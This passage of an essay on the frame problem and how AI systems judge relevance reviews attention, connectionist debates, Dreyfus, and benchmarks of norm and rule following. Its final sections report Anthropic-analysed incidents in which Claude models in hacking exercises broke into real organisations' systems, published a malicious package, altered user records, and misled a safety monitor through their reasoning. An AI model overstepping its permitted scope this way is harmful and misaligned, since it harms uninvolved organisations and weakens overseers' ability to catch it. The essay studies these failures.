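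Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. QKᵀ multiplies each query by each key, which gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps them from growing too large. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values.

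In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model is updating "shout" in a text of three tokens, "smoke", "library" and "shout". The query for "shout" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "smoke", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "library" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "shout". Each key has four entries, so the model divides each dot product of query and key by 2, the square root of 4. Each value is a single number to keep the example short, and positive values make later layers favour shouting.

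| Token | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| smoke | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| library | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | −3 | −0.73 |
| shout | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The output is about −0.07, slightly against shouting. "Smoke" has almost three times the weight of "library", but the value for "library" is larger in magnitude and affects the output more. Anyone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that "smoke" had determined the output.

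There are other reasons not to treat a high weight as a judgement of relevance. The weights have to add up to 1, so a token can get a high weight even if nothing in the text matters. A real model also has many layers, each with many attention heads that run this calculation in parallel. After a few layers, the numbers at "library" include information from the words around it, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word alone. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that they could often change the weights in an earlier type of network drastically with almost no effect on its answer.

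A better test is to interfere with the model. Millière and Buckner stress that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In one experiment they describe, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is good evidence that it had relied on that information. Researchers could test a norm the same way, by removing the smoke from the description, or information about the smoke from the model's internal states, and checking whether the advice changes.

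Attention also doesn't ignore things in Dennett's sense. In the standard design, the model scores each token against itself and every earlier one. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is about 50 million scores per head in each layer. This is closer to R2D1's method than to Dennett's ideal, but unlike R2D1, the model runs on hardware fast enough to finish in time. Some newer designs save work by scoring only part of the text, but they need a quick way to choose which part.

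Attention can only weigh what is in the model's input. If the text doesn't mention smoke, "smoke" gets no weight. The model may still draw on general knowledge from its training, such as that libraries can catch fire, but that knowledge doesn't include the fact that this library has caught fire.

### Whether networks inherit the problem

Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined the claim that the frame problem is unsolvable for classical cognitive science but easy for networks. They focused on intrinsic representations, whose own structure enforces the constraints that hold in the world. In a scale model, for example, pushing a toy wagon also moves the toy bomb on it, so nobody has to infer that the bomb will move. Dennett's first robot would have survived with such a representation.

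Haselager and Van Rappard concluded that the frame problem is "no less serious" for networks than for classical systems. A network spreads each piece of information over many units, which looks promising, but they doubted that such representations could hold and process large amounts of information with a complex structure. They also questioned whether the small networks that seemed to manage it would scale up.

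Their worry about structure belongs to an older dispute. *Explainability Through Systematicity* recounts Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that networks are badly suited to explain why. Norms depend on this kind of structure. A librarian may tell a reader to be quiet, but it would be odd for the reader to say it to the librarian. A system that registered only "librarian", "reader" and "be quiet" couldn't distinguish the two cases.

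This part of the case is much weaker now. Language models routinely keep track of who did what to whom, in texts far longer than anything a network of 1998 could process. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where every verb stood right next to its subject. The models still matched verbs to subjects correctly when many words separated them, which would be hard to explain if networks only stored which words occur together.

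The conclusion could still be right for another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard, and Richard Samuels's *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010), for the view that the problem arguably arises in networks too. Fodor's isotropy doesn't depend on the format in which a machine stores its knowledge, so a network must still have learned when the visitor's coat matters.

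A result from the theory of computation supports this. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* defines the task of choosing a rational action, given a representation of a situation and a set of possible actions. Some versions of this task are intractable, which means that they require an impractical amount of computation for all but very small inputs. As its title indicates, the paper extends the difficulty to evolution, so one can't assume that slow adaptation has already solved the problem. Whether training a network could solve it is a similar question. But these results concern what it takes to get every case right, and neither people nor robots have to do that. For a library robot, the result means that training can't guarantee good choices in every situation, though few engineers would expect it to.

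The more serious objection is that a network learns relevance from past cases and may get it wrong in new ones. Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, handling cases close to the training examples, from extrapolation, handling cases unlike any of them. They describe a more sophisticated sceptical view on which language models mostly succeed at interpolation and are unreliable at extrapolation. Sceptics can point to cases where a trivial change of wording made a model fail a task it had seemed to master.

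Learned models move the qualification problem from the designer's rules to the training data. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of notices that "the alarm is being tested" means people should carry on as they were. A caretaker then writes, "The alarm is being tested, and the smell of burning is getting stronger." A model that relied on the familiar phrase would tell readers to stay in their seats. A good current model would probably not make this mistake, because plenty of text connects a smell of burning with danger. It is more likely to fail on combinations that people have rarely written about, and nobody can list those in advance.

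Some sceptics go further and argue that a system trained to predict tokens can't be doing anything else, and so can't be sensitive to relevance. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy" because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They seem right. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, but someone who whispers in a library is also responding to a norm.

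So the objection about new cases doesn't show that networks lack a sense of relevance. How well a model judges relevance depends on how well it generalises, which experiments can measure and which may differ between models. The objection also applies to people to some extent. A new librarian who has never seen a film crew in the reading room may not know which rules still hold.

### Skill without a problem to solve

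Dreyfus took a third view, that a skilled person at work never faces the frame problem. *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) reports his claim that AI based on Heidegger's philosophy would neither ignore the problem nor solve it, but show "why it doesn't occur". Crease gives the example of betting on horses. A programmer can list the horse's age, its record and the jockey's history, but the horse's allergies, the state of the track and the jockey's mood may matter too. Someone who works through such factors bets like a novice. On Dreyfus's account, the expert relies on no set method.

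Dreyfus took from Heidegger the idea that people at ease in a place don't first perceive neutral objects and then attach uses to them. Someone leaving a room responds to the situation by going out, without noticing a door and inferring that it opens. In the best cases, they don't experience the door at all. From Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he took an account of how people acquire this ease. Experience changes how things look to us, so that we tell situations apart more and more finely. If a response turns out badly, we learn to see a difference we had missed. A person who knows a city well can see where to turn from the familiar look of the streets, without consulting stored facts about the city.

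If this is right, a regular library visitor sees the room as a place for low voices and speaks quietly, without ever selecting the norm of quiet from among thousands of norms.

Phil Agre and David Chapman tried to program part of Heidegger's idea. Their program, Pengi, played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented a block by the role it could play at that moment, rather than as an object with properties, and treated all blocks in the same role alike. Dreyfus thought Agre had understood Heidegger well in this respect, but objected that the programmers had decided beforehand everything that could ever be relevant, and that Pengi learned nothing. He had more hope for Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of attractors, stable patterns that its activity tends to settle into.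 These patterns sort situations by the response they call for.

Wheeler shares much of this outlook. To explain how an agent moves between contexts, he proposes a system in which each part's influence partly determines, and partly depends on, the influence of many others.

A language model resembles these proposals in some ways. Unlike Pengi, it has learned its distinctions from a huge number of examples and doesn't store them as a list of rules. Each token's effect depends on the others around it, which is a little like Wheeler's description, although within one pass the influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Its training also includes people's rankings of responses, which provide some feedback on whether a response went well. But it has no body or needs, and its weights usually stay fixed once people are using it. If it tells a visitor to hush and the visitor bursts into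 tears, this can affect its responses for the rest of the conversation, but it won't change how the model responds to the next visitor.

*The Metaphysics We Train (2026)* extends Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI to deep learning and the transformer. It argues that the underlying problem is the view of the world these tools embody, rather than the choice of architecture or training objective. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) reach a related conclusion. On their definition, an agent grounds a symbol by experiencing the contexts where its use is relevant, and the agent's own goals determine what is relevant. They think any machine that is to acquire meaning from language must deal with a contemporary version of the frame problem.

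If relevance does depend on having needs, a model trained on text has at best a secondhand sense of it, learned from what people with bodies found important and wrote about. That sense is likely to have gaps where people don't bother to write things down, such as how close a robot can push a trolley to someone's chair before it becomes annoying.

But a sense of relevance learned from human text suits norms better than many other skills. By Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm exists only if people demand that others follow it, and people make most of their demands in words. They complain, apologise, give advice and write to newspapers about noise in libraries. The needs that matter are also mostly other people's, so a robot can learn that noise distracts readers without finding it distracting itself. Dreyfus's argument is therefore stronger against a text-trained model that has to steer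 the trolley than against one that has to judge whether it may speak.

### A model that writes a smaller model

A designer can use a learned network only to find what is relevant and use a separate component for the reasoning. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built such a system, which they present as work on the frame problem in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They wanted to explain how people can draw on anything they know and still reason consistently about the case at hand. They hypothesize that the mind builds a small model for each new situation and reasons inside it.

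They write the ideal as P(A | τ, K), the probability of an answer A given the problem τ and all of one's background knowledge K. Calculating this is usually infeasible, so the reasoner approximates it twice:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

K′ is the small part of K that is relevant, and M is the model built from it. The system constructs M for short stories about sports contests, using the language model Llama 3.1 70B:

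1. **Translation.** The language model turns each sentence into a line of code. "Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie" becomes a condition that uses a function called "lost", which nothing has defined yet.
2. **Retrieval.** The language model describes in ordinary English what else matters and how, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster. It also lists which factors depend on which. It produces eight versions, scores them, and keeps the best.
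3. **Programming.** The language model writes a probabilistic program, meaning one that includes random choices, to match the description. The system checks that the program runs.
4. **Inference.** The program simulates the contest over and over with random strengths and efforts. The system throws out every run that contradicts the reported results and takes its answers from the rest, until it has 500 or 1,000 of them.

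In one story, Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first tug-of-war match. The program for this story multiplied an injured athlete's pull by 0.7 in later matches. An athlete with a strength of 100 who makes 80% of full effort would pull 80 when healthy but 56 when injured, and so would lose to an opponent who pulls 60 if injured. Nobody had programmed shoulder injuries into the system.

In the first experiment, 78 people read stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. They were given a full explanation of how strength and effort (or, for biathlon, shooting accuracy) affect the result. Each story came with eight questions, such as how strong an athlete was, how hard they had tried in a certain match, and who would win the next one. In the second experiment, 80 people read the same 18 stories with only a brief background, so they had to fill in the connections themselves.

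The third experiment added facts the researchers hadn't thought of. Twenty people made up details that would change their prediction, such as an energy drink or a competitor's lack of experience. Another 20 people then judged nine stories containing such details.

Wong and colleagues compared people's answers with those of their system and of the same language model working alone, with and without written reasoning. In all three experiments, the combined system matched participants' answers about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. It generally matched them more closely than the language model alone did, with the largest advantage in the third experiment, though the two did about equally well in biathlon. The language model alone tended to give too much weight to surprises. After one unexpected loss, it might rate a usually successful athlete below a usually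 unsuccessful one, whereas people still considered the rest of the record.

So the language model was better at finding what matters than at weighing it. If this holds more widely, it is encouraging for the relevance problem, because logic programs could never find what matters on their own. But the model was an open one already well behind the best of its time, and Wong and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to do better both alone and inside the system.

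The third experiment was also less open-ended than it sounds. The researchers kept nine of 81 invented details, choosing ones about a single athlete and a single event or trait, and leaving out general facts such as rain. The system also couldn't handle "after the injury" properly until the researchers supplied code for the order of events. Most importantly, each new detail had its own sentence in a short story where almost every sentence mattered, so the system had to work out what a pulled muscle implies without having to find the injury among 5,000 other facts.

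### From tug-of-war to the reading room

The design would suit norms in some respects. Given a description of the library on a Saturday morning, the language model could list what matters there (whether story hour has begun, whether anyone is trying to work, how urgent the robot's message is) and write a program connecting these to how much a spoken message would bother people. The designers wouldn't need to foresee this combination. As with stored norms, a librarian could correct the program, for instance by adding the man with the newspaper. The program would also treat related questions consistently, so the robot wouldn't decide that the room was too quiet for a phone call but fine for an announcement.

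The numbers in a program about norms would be harder to justify. The language model's factor of 0.7 for a pulled muscle was a guess, but one could check it against what injured athletes can do. A norm program would need a figure for how far a medical emergency weakens the duty of quiet, and people could only check that against what the community demands, which differs between places and isn't always settled. Wong and colleagues measured how closely the system matched people's judgements, which would be a fairly good standard for norms, since those judgements are most of the available evidence. But the sports programs only predict what will happen, while a norm program would also have to represent what the robot owes to whom, and whether one duty cancels another or merely outweighs it, as in the case of Ann's promise.

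Time is another obstacle. Writing eight descriptions and a program and then running hundreds of simulations takes far longer than a person takes to silence a phone. The robot could store programs for familiar situations, indexed by context, but it would then have to recognise which one to use.

The first approximation in the formula, from K to K′, is accurate only if K′ contains everything that makes a real difference. Like an explicit reasoner that works from a language model's labels, the program can't detect an omission. The system scores its eight descriptions with the same language model that wrote them, then discards the worse ones. If the model doesn't connect a smell of burning with whether to speak up, it may leave the smell out of all eight descriptions and still give the best of them a high score.

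## Tests and incidents involving learned models

Researchers can measure how often a learned model overlooks a relevant fact, such as a smell of burning. But in many tests they list the facts or offer a choice of actions, which already settles much of what is relevant. A high score on such a test is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can find what is relevant on its own.

### Ten facts about a city

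In 2025, Shoko Oka's *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* tested 13 model set-ups with a prompt that supplies almost all the information needed. The model plays a city guide helping a visitor who wants to go to the library. The prompt lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, mimosa in bloom, free ice cream at a shopping mall, train delays, and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to decide which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds that a path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, which makes the train delays relevant.

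Each set-up answered five times, and each answer could earn up to 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine set-ups used small open models. The best of them, Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and Phi-1 scored zero every time.

Oka suggests that some of these models may be acquiring the capacities needed to handle the frame problem, but the scores are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o was the only grader, and it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. There is no human baseline, so it is hard to know whether 53.6 is a good score. The prompt also doesn't say where the library, the café and the unsafe building are, so there is no correct route, and the grader could judge only whether an answer sounded sensible.

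A perfect score on a closed list of facts would show little about a model's ability to judge relevance. The model can check ten facts one by one in a moment, which R2D1 could not do with its thousands of implications. The model can also tell from the prompt that only some of the facts matter. A robot on a real street would have neither the list nor the hint, and would have to notice the cracks in the building on its own.

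### Moral cases with the clutter left in

Writers of moral test cases usually leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a choice between two acts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that the writer has then already identified much of what is morally relevant, so the model doesn't have to.

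The researchers compared two sets of cases. For the first, they had six language models and some members of the public answer 12 cases from published collections. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the one that better identified the morally important features. Four of the six models beat the human answers. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53% of the time.

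For the second set, the researchers used 12 new cases, removed the morally loaded words, and placed the important features among irrelevant details. Three of the models now did worse than people, and the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst; an assessor preferred its answer only about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers, also recruited for the study, did no better than the public.

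The reversal suggests that some models relied on how the published cases were written. But besides the irrelevant details, the two experiments differed in their cases, human answers and assessors, and the models may have seen the published cases during training. Giving a model the same case with and without the irrelevant details would better isolate their effect. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

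*MoReBench* (2025) sets a more demanding task. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend made to show they care. Nearly 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. A language model graded the written reasoning of 14 models, including itself, on half of the dilemmas. On average, the models met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 81.1% of those for avoiding harmful advice. Scores for identifying considerations ranged from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. In one dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

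A model can lose marks here for a point it considered but left out as too obvious. Some smaller models outscored larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they reasoned at greater length. For the closed models, the graders usually saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left points out. The models' percentages can't be compared with a human one, because the researchers scored the experts' answers on a different measure.

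The scoring also mostly rewards models for mentioning considerations. Fewer than one criterion in ten penalises a model, so a model that listed every consideration it could generate would do well on identification. The researchers partly correct for this with a second overall score that accounts for length. But a robot also needs to leave out irrelevant considerations, which a list of points to mention measures poorly.

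A model may mention the right points without using them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues also want tests to take account of morally irrelevant considerations, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Changing one detail at a time, such as the smoke in the library or the colour of the visitor's coat, would help address both concerns.

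### Choosing an action on video

A robot normally has to find the relevant norms in what it sees. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. The model has to choose the best of five actions and the best of five reasons for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. A norm of safety favours keeping a distance, and a norm of cooperation favours helping, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there. The questions cover seven kinds of norm, including privacy, politeness and personal space.

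People got both parts right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. The researchers designed the test to produce a large gap by removing questions that a model could answer without the video and requiring two people to agree on each answer. The annotators were all from the United States, so the answers reflect American norms. The models tested are also well behind those now in use.

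The researchers read the written reasoning for 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms, and under 25% to misperceiving the scene. Typically a model correctly identified what was happening but judged the wrong behaviour to be sensible. Ranking two conflicting norms wrongly accounted for a larger share of errors among the better models, and a still larger share among people.

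Another part of the experiment bears on systems in which one model describes a scene and another program reasons about the norms. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a detailed description of each video and gave other models the description instead of the pictures. GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0%, only slightly above the 17.7% it scored with no information about the scene. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 45.3% to 30.7%. The descriptions evidently left out much of what these models needed, such as where people were standing and how they looked. A stronger model would write better descriptions, but it would still have to predict which details the reasoner would need.

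Context indexing worked better. For each new video, the researchers looked up the five most similar situations in their collection and showed GPT-4o the right answers for those. This raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, whereas five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. Retrieving norms by context therefore helped even a model that had presumably read about most of them in training. GPT-4o still scored more than 40 points below people.

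### Following many rules at once

Companies often give a model its rules in a long set of written instructions that precedes the conversation. The model then has access to all the rules but may still fail to follow some of them. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews the research on this. In a 2025 test called IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues told 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them, and the errors were mostly omissions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) adds that the strongest models stayed reliable up to a certain number of instructions and then declined more sharply.

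Kutomanov also reports a 2026 test of five models by Eliav, in which almost no answer followed every rule once there were 80. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. Part of the decline may also come from conflicts between rules. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that adding instructions hurts performance partly because more of them conflict.

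These tests measure a different ability from the one a library robot needs. Every word on the IFScale list has to go into the report, so the model never has to decide which instructions apply. A robot with 500 norms would have to follow perhaps five at a time and ignore the rest. This might be easier because it has fewer norms to follow at once, or harder because it has to work out which ones apply.

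One older result that Kutomanov describes does concern finding the right instruction. In a 2024 test called MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images over a conversation of up to 20 turns, during which they received up to six lasting requirements, such as how long an answer should be. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that the models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The models had been able to follow many of the requirements they broke, but had failed to apply them at the right moment.

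### Picking the rules out of a long document

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent test of rule selection, comes closer to the norm problem. It tested 11 models on 240 problems in six fields, each with real rule documents and a set of files about an invented case. To work out someone's tax, for example, a model might have to find the residency rule in one document, the days the person spent in the country in a spreadsheet, and their royalties in another file. A problem needed about nine rules on average.

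Each model attempted three tasks: identifying the applicable rules and how they depended on one another, solving the problem with the correct rules supplied, and solving the problem starting from the full documents. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average score on each task.

| Field | Identifying the rules | Solving with the rules supplied | Solving from the full documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tax | 65.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
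| Games | 67.8% | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Software policy | 67.4% | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 64.8% | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| Procurement | 57.8% | 43.1% | 26.9% |
| PostgreSQL (a database system) | 47.3% | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 60.4% | 55.3% |

Supplying the rules raised GPT-6.1-Sol's average by only five points and the other models' averages by between three and ten, which suggests that finding the rules was not the main obstacle. Procurement was an exception, with a gain of 16 points. In tax, GPT-6.1-Sol did almost equally well with or without the rules supplied, although it scored only 65.4% when asked to set them out. It had apparently either used rules that it did not list or worked out the connections between rules better in practice than it could draw them.

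Even when given the rules, the model had to search the files for the facts relevant to each rule and reason from them correctly. The scores don't measure these two steps separately, but they are consistent with the argument that a finite list of norms is fairly easy to search, while the facts that bear on each norm are harder to find.

The test has no human score for comparison, although human experts solved every problem to check that it had only one answer. Yuan and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which they used to build the problems, or any of Anthropic's models, and they limited each attempt to 30 minutes. The figures therefore probably understate what the best models could do at the end of 2026.

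Results of this kind date quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined how models handle rules with chains of exceptions, where one exception cancels another, as in the case of Ann's promise. It recorded a set of specific failures in March 2026, most of which had disappeared from the strongest models when the researchers retested them. The researchers then wrote 20 harder cases about construction, and three of the four set-ups they tried failed one case, which involved a gap in an exception. A program that executes the rules step by step got all 20 right, but the researchers had encoded the rules for it, so it did not have to find them itself.

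### Exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Unlike in the tests above, nobody put a question to the model. Each incident began as an exercise to measure hacking skill, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it entered systems belonging to real organisations.

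A model's task in the exercise is to break into the target, but breaking into anyone's computer outside the exercise without permission is forbidden. A model therefore had to recognise when it had left the exercise, and the instructions didn't list which systems were part of it.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, attacked it, downloaded user records and altered some of them. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target machine when that machine shut down on schedule, began searching nearby, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach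 and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model then entered an outside machine.

The models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in such exercises. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing.

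In its first account, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic covered three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, and the company inferred that they believed this. It withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

### Mistaken about the context, or careless of the signs

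On one reading, the models misjudged the context. It was reasonable to assume a simulation, since the instructions described one and exercises like this are nearly always simulated. Many of the models' training tasks were also simulated, which Anthropic notes may make them more likely to assume a simulation when the context is unclear.

Bayes' rule makes this reading plausible up to a point. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to its surroundings being simulated. It then encounters evidence that is 20 times likelier on the real internet than in a simulation, such as a genuine security certificate. The probability that the internet is real rises only from 0.1% to about 2%, so it is still reasonable for the model to treat its surroundings as simulated. After a second independent sign of the same strength, the probability is about 29%, and after a third it is 89%. Although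 these numbers are invented, they show that a strong expectation can justify dismissing the first sign but not a long series of them.

Mythos 5 received such a series. Anthropic later showed the outputs from its session, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated them that way in only 1% of its actions. It described most of the rest as part of the simulation, and in 27% of cases it did not address whether the system was real. When security companies installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

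After long deliberation and several experiments, the research model concluded that somebody had built a convincing copy of the internet. It classed 31% of its observations as signs of a real internet, whereas a fresh instance of the model classed 66% of the same observations that way. The belief that the internet is a copy is almost impossible to correct, because a model that holds it can treat any sign of a real internet, however strong, as evidence of a better copy.

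The other reading is that the models detected the signs but gave them too little weight. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from particular moments in the sessions with its input changed. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before |
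| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before it acted | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with its system 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
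| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | Engaged with it 23% of the time, mostly by reading pages |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | Never engaged with it |

Simple misjudgement does not easily explain the first row. With the added signs, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, just before it committed to publishing the package, rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed. In one follow-up, it put the chance that it was dealing with a real outside system at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called this figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. A 5% chance of harming strangers is a strong reason to stop and check when doing so would only leave an exercise unfinished.

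But the plain statement did stop Mythos 5 from using the original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. So the norm against attacking real systems had some influence on its behavior. Mythos 5 seems to have applied the norm only once it was certain that the system was real, though even a modest probability should have been enough.

Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal states. The tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 called them simulated. The company considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions. It didn't find that the model was knowingly dishonest.

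The second reading therefore fits Mythos 5 better, though misjudgement also played a part. The research model is closer to the first. It tested its surroundings and stopped when it finally recognised the name of a real company. But it tended to interpret the evidence in favour of continuing, and its stopping was partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs Anthropic restarted from that moment. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

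The assigned task seems to have influenced what each model treated as relevant, much as a robot's task, such as making tea or cleaning the cupboard, determines which facts about a cup matter. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the exercise without a penalty, the model gave up in every run soon after its target shut down. Without that option, the model treated any machine it could reach as one that might hold the information it was looking for, and gave less weight to who owned the machine.

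Opus 4.7 doesn't fit either reading well. It recognised that the company was real but attacked anyway because it assumed the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers restarted its session at key moments, it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of runs. When asked directly whether it had permission, it usually said yes. When then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's working system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. It could apply the norm correctly when questioned, but it rarely considered permission unprompted. This case is the closest to the relevance problem of the three Anthropic studied in depth.

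The results for the reminders in the table resemble those from MMMT-IF. An instruction had the most effect when it was the last text in the model's input, and much less after three turns of the model's own activity. That activity can outweigh a norm even though the norm is still in the text. The "sleeping dog" strategy of loading the right norms at the start of a task and leaving them alone may therefore be less safe for a language model than for a program that stores norms explicitly.

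A second model that reads the first one's reasoning can repeat its mistake. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a language model to look for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

### Answers to questions and behaviour without them

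Tests can compare models with people and vary one thing at a time. The incidents had no human comparison, so no one knows how often a human security tester given the same misleading instructions would make the same mistakes. The incidents also don't show how often models make these mistakes. Anthropic found only these four incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, but its first scan picked out just 9.2 million of those transcripts for possible signs of internet access, and few of the tasks were likely to lead a model to misuse it.

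The incidents show what models did over 10 to 34 hours of work when nobody pointed out the relevant fact, and on this point they conflict with the more encouraging tests. Mythos 5 would have scored fairly well on a test that presented separate pieces of evidence and asked whether each came from a real system. Opus 4.7 would have received full marks on a test that asked who had authorised its access. Each model failed during a task in which it had to raise the question itself.

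The incidents also suggest a different difficulty from the one in *EgoNormia*, which attributes most errors to poor judgement of which behaviour was sensible. In the incidents, the models could usually state the right norm when asked. The two findings are compatible, because the norm against breaking into a stranger's computer is simpler than the norms for helping someone out of the mud. But training on more examples of norms, which Rezaei and colleagues recommend, might do little for a model that can already state the norm but fails to raise it unprompted.

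Training can apparently also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, including some where the right response was to accept failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It has since built such an exercise. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer.

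These figures are difficult to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their rate on the real internet could be much lower if they can tell the difference, or about the same if they would dismiss signs that it is real, as Mythos 5 did. A simulated exercise cannot easily show which is true, and a more realistic simulation gives a model more reason to suspect that the real internet is also simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet, after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access for a test.
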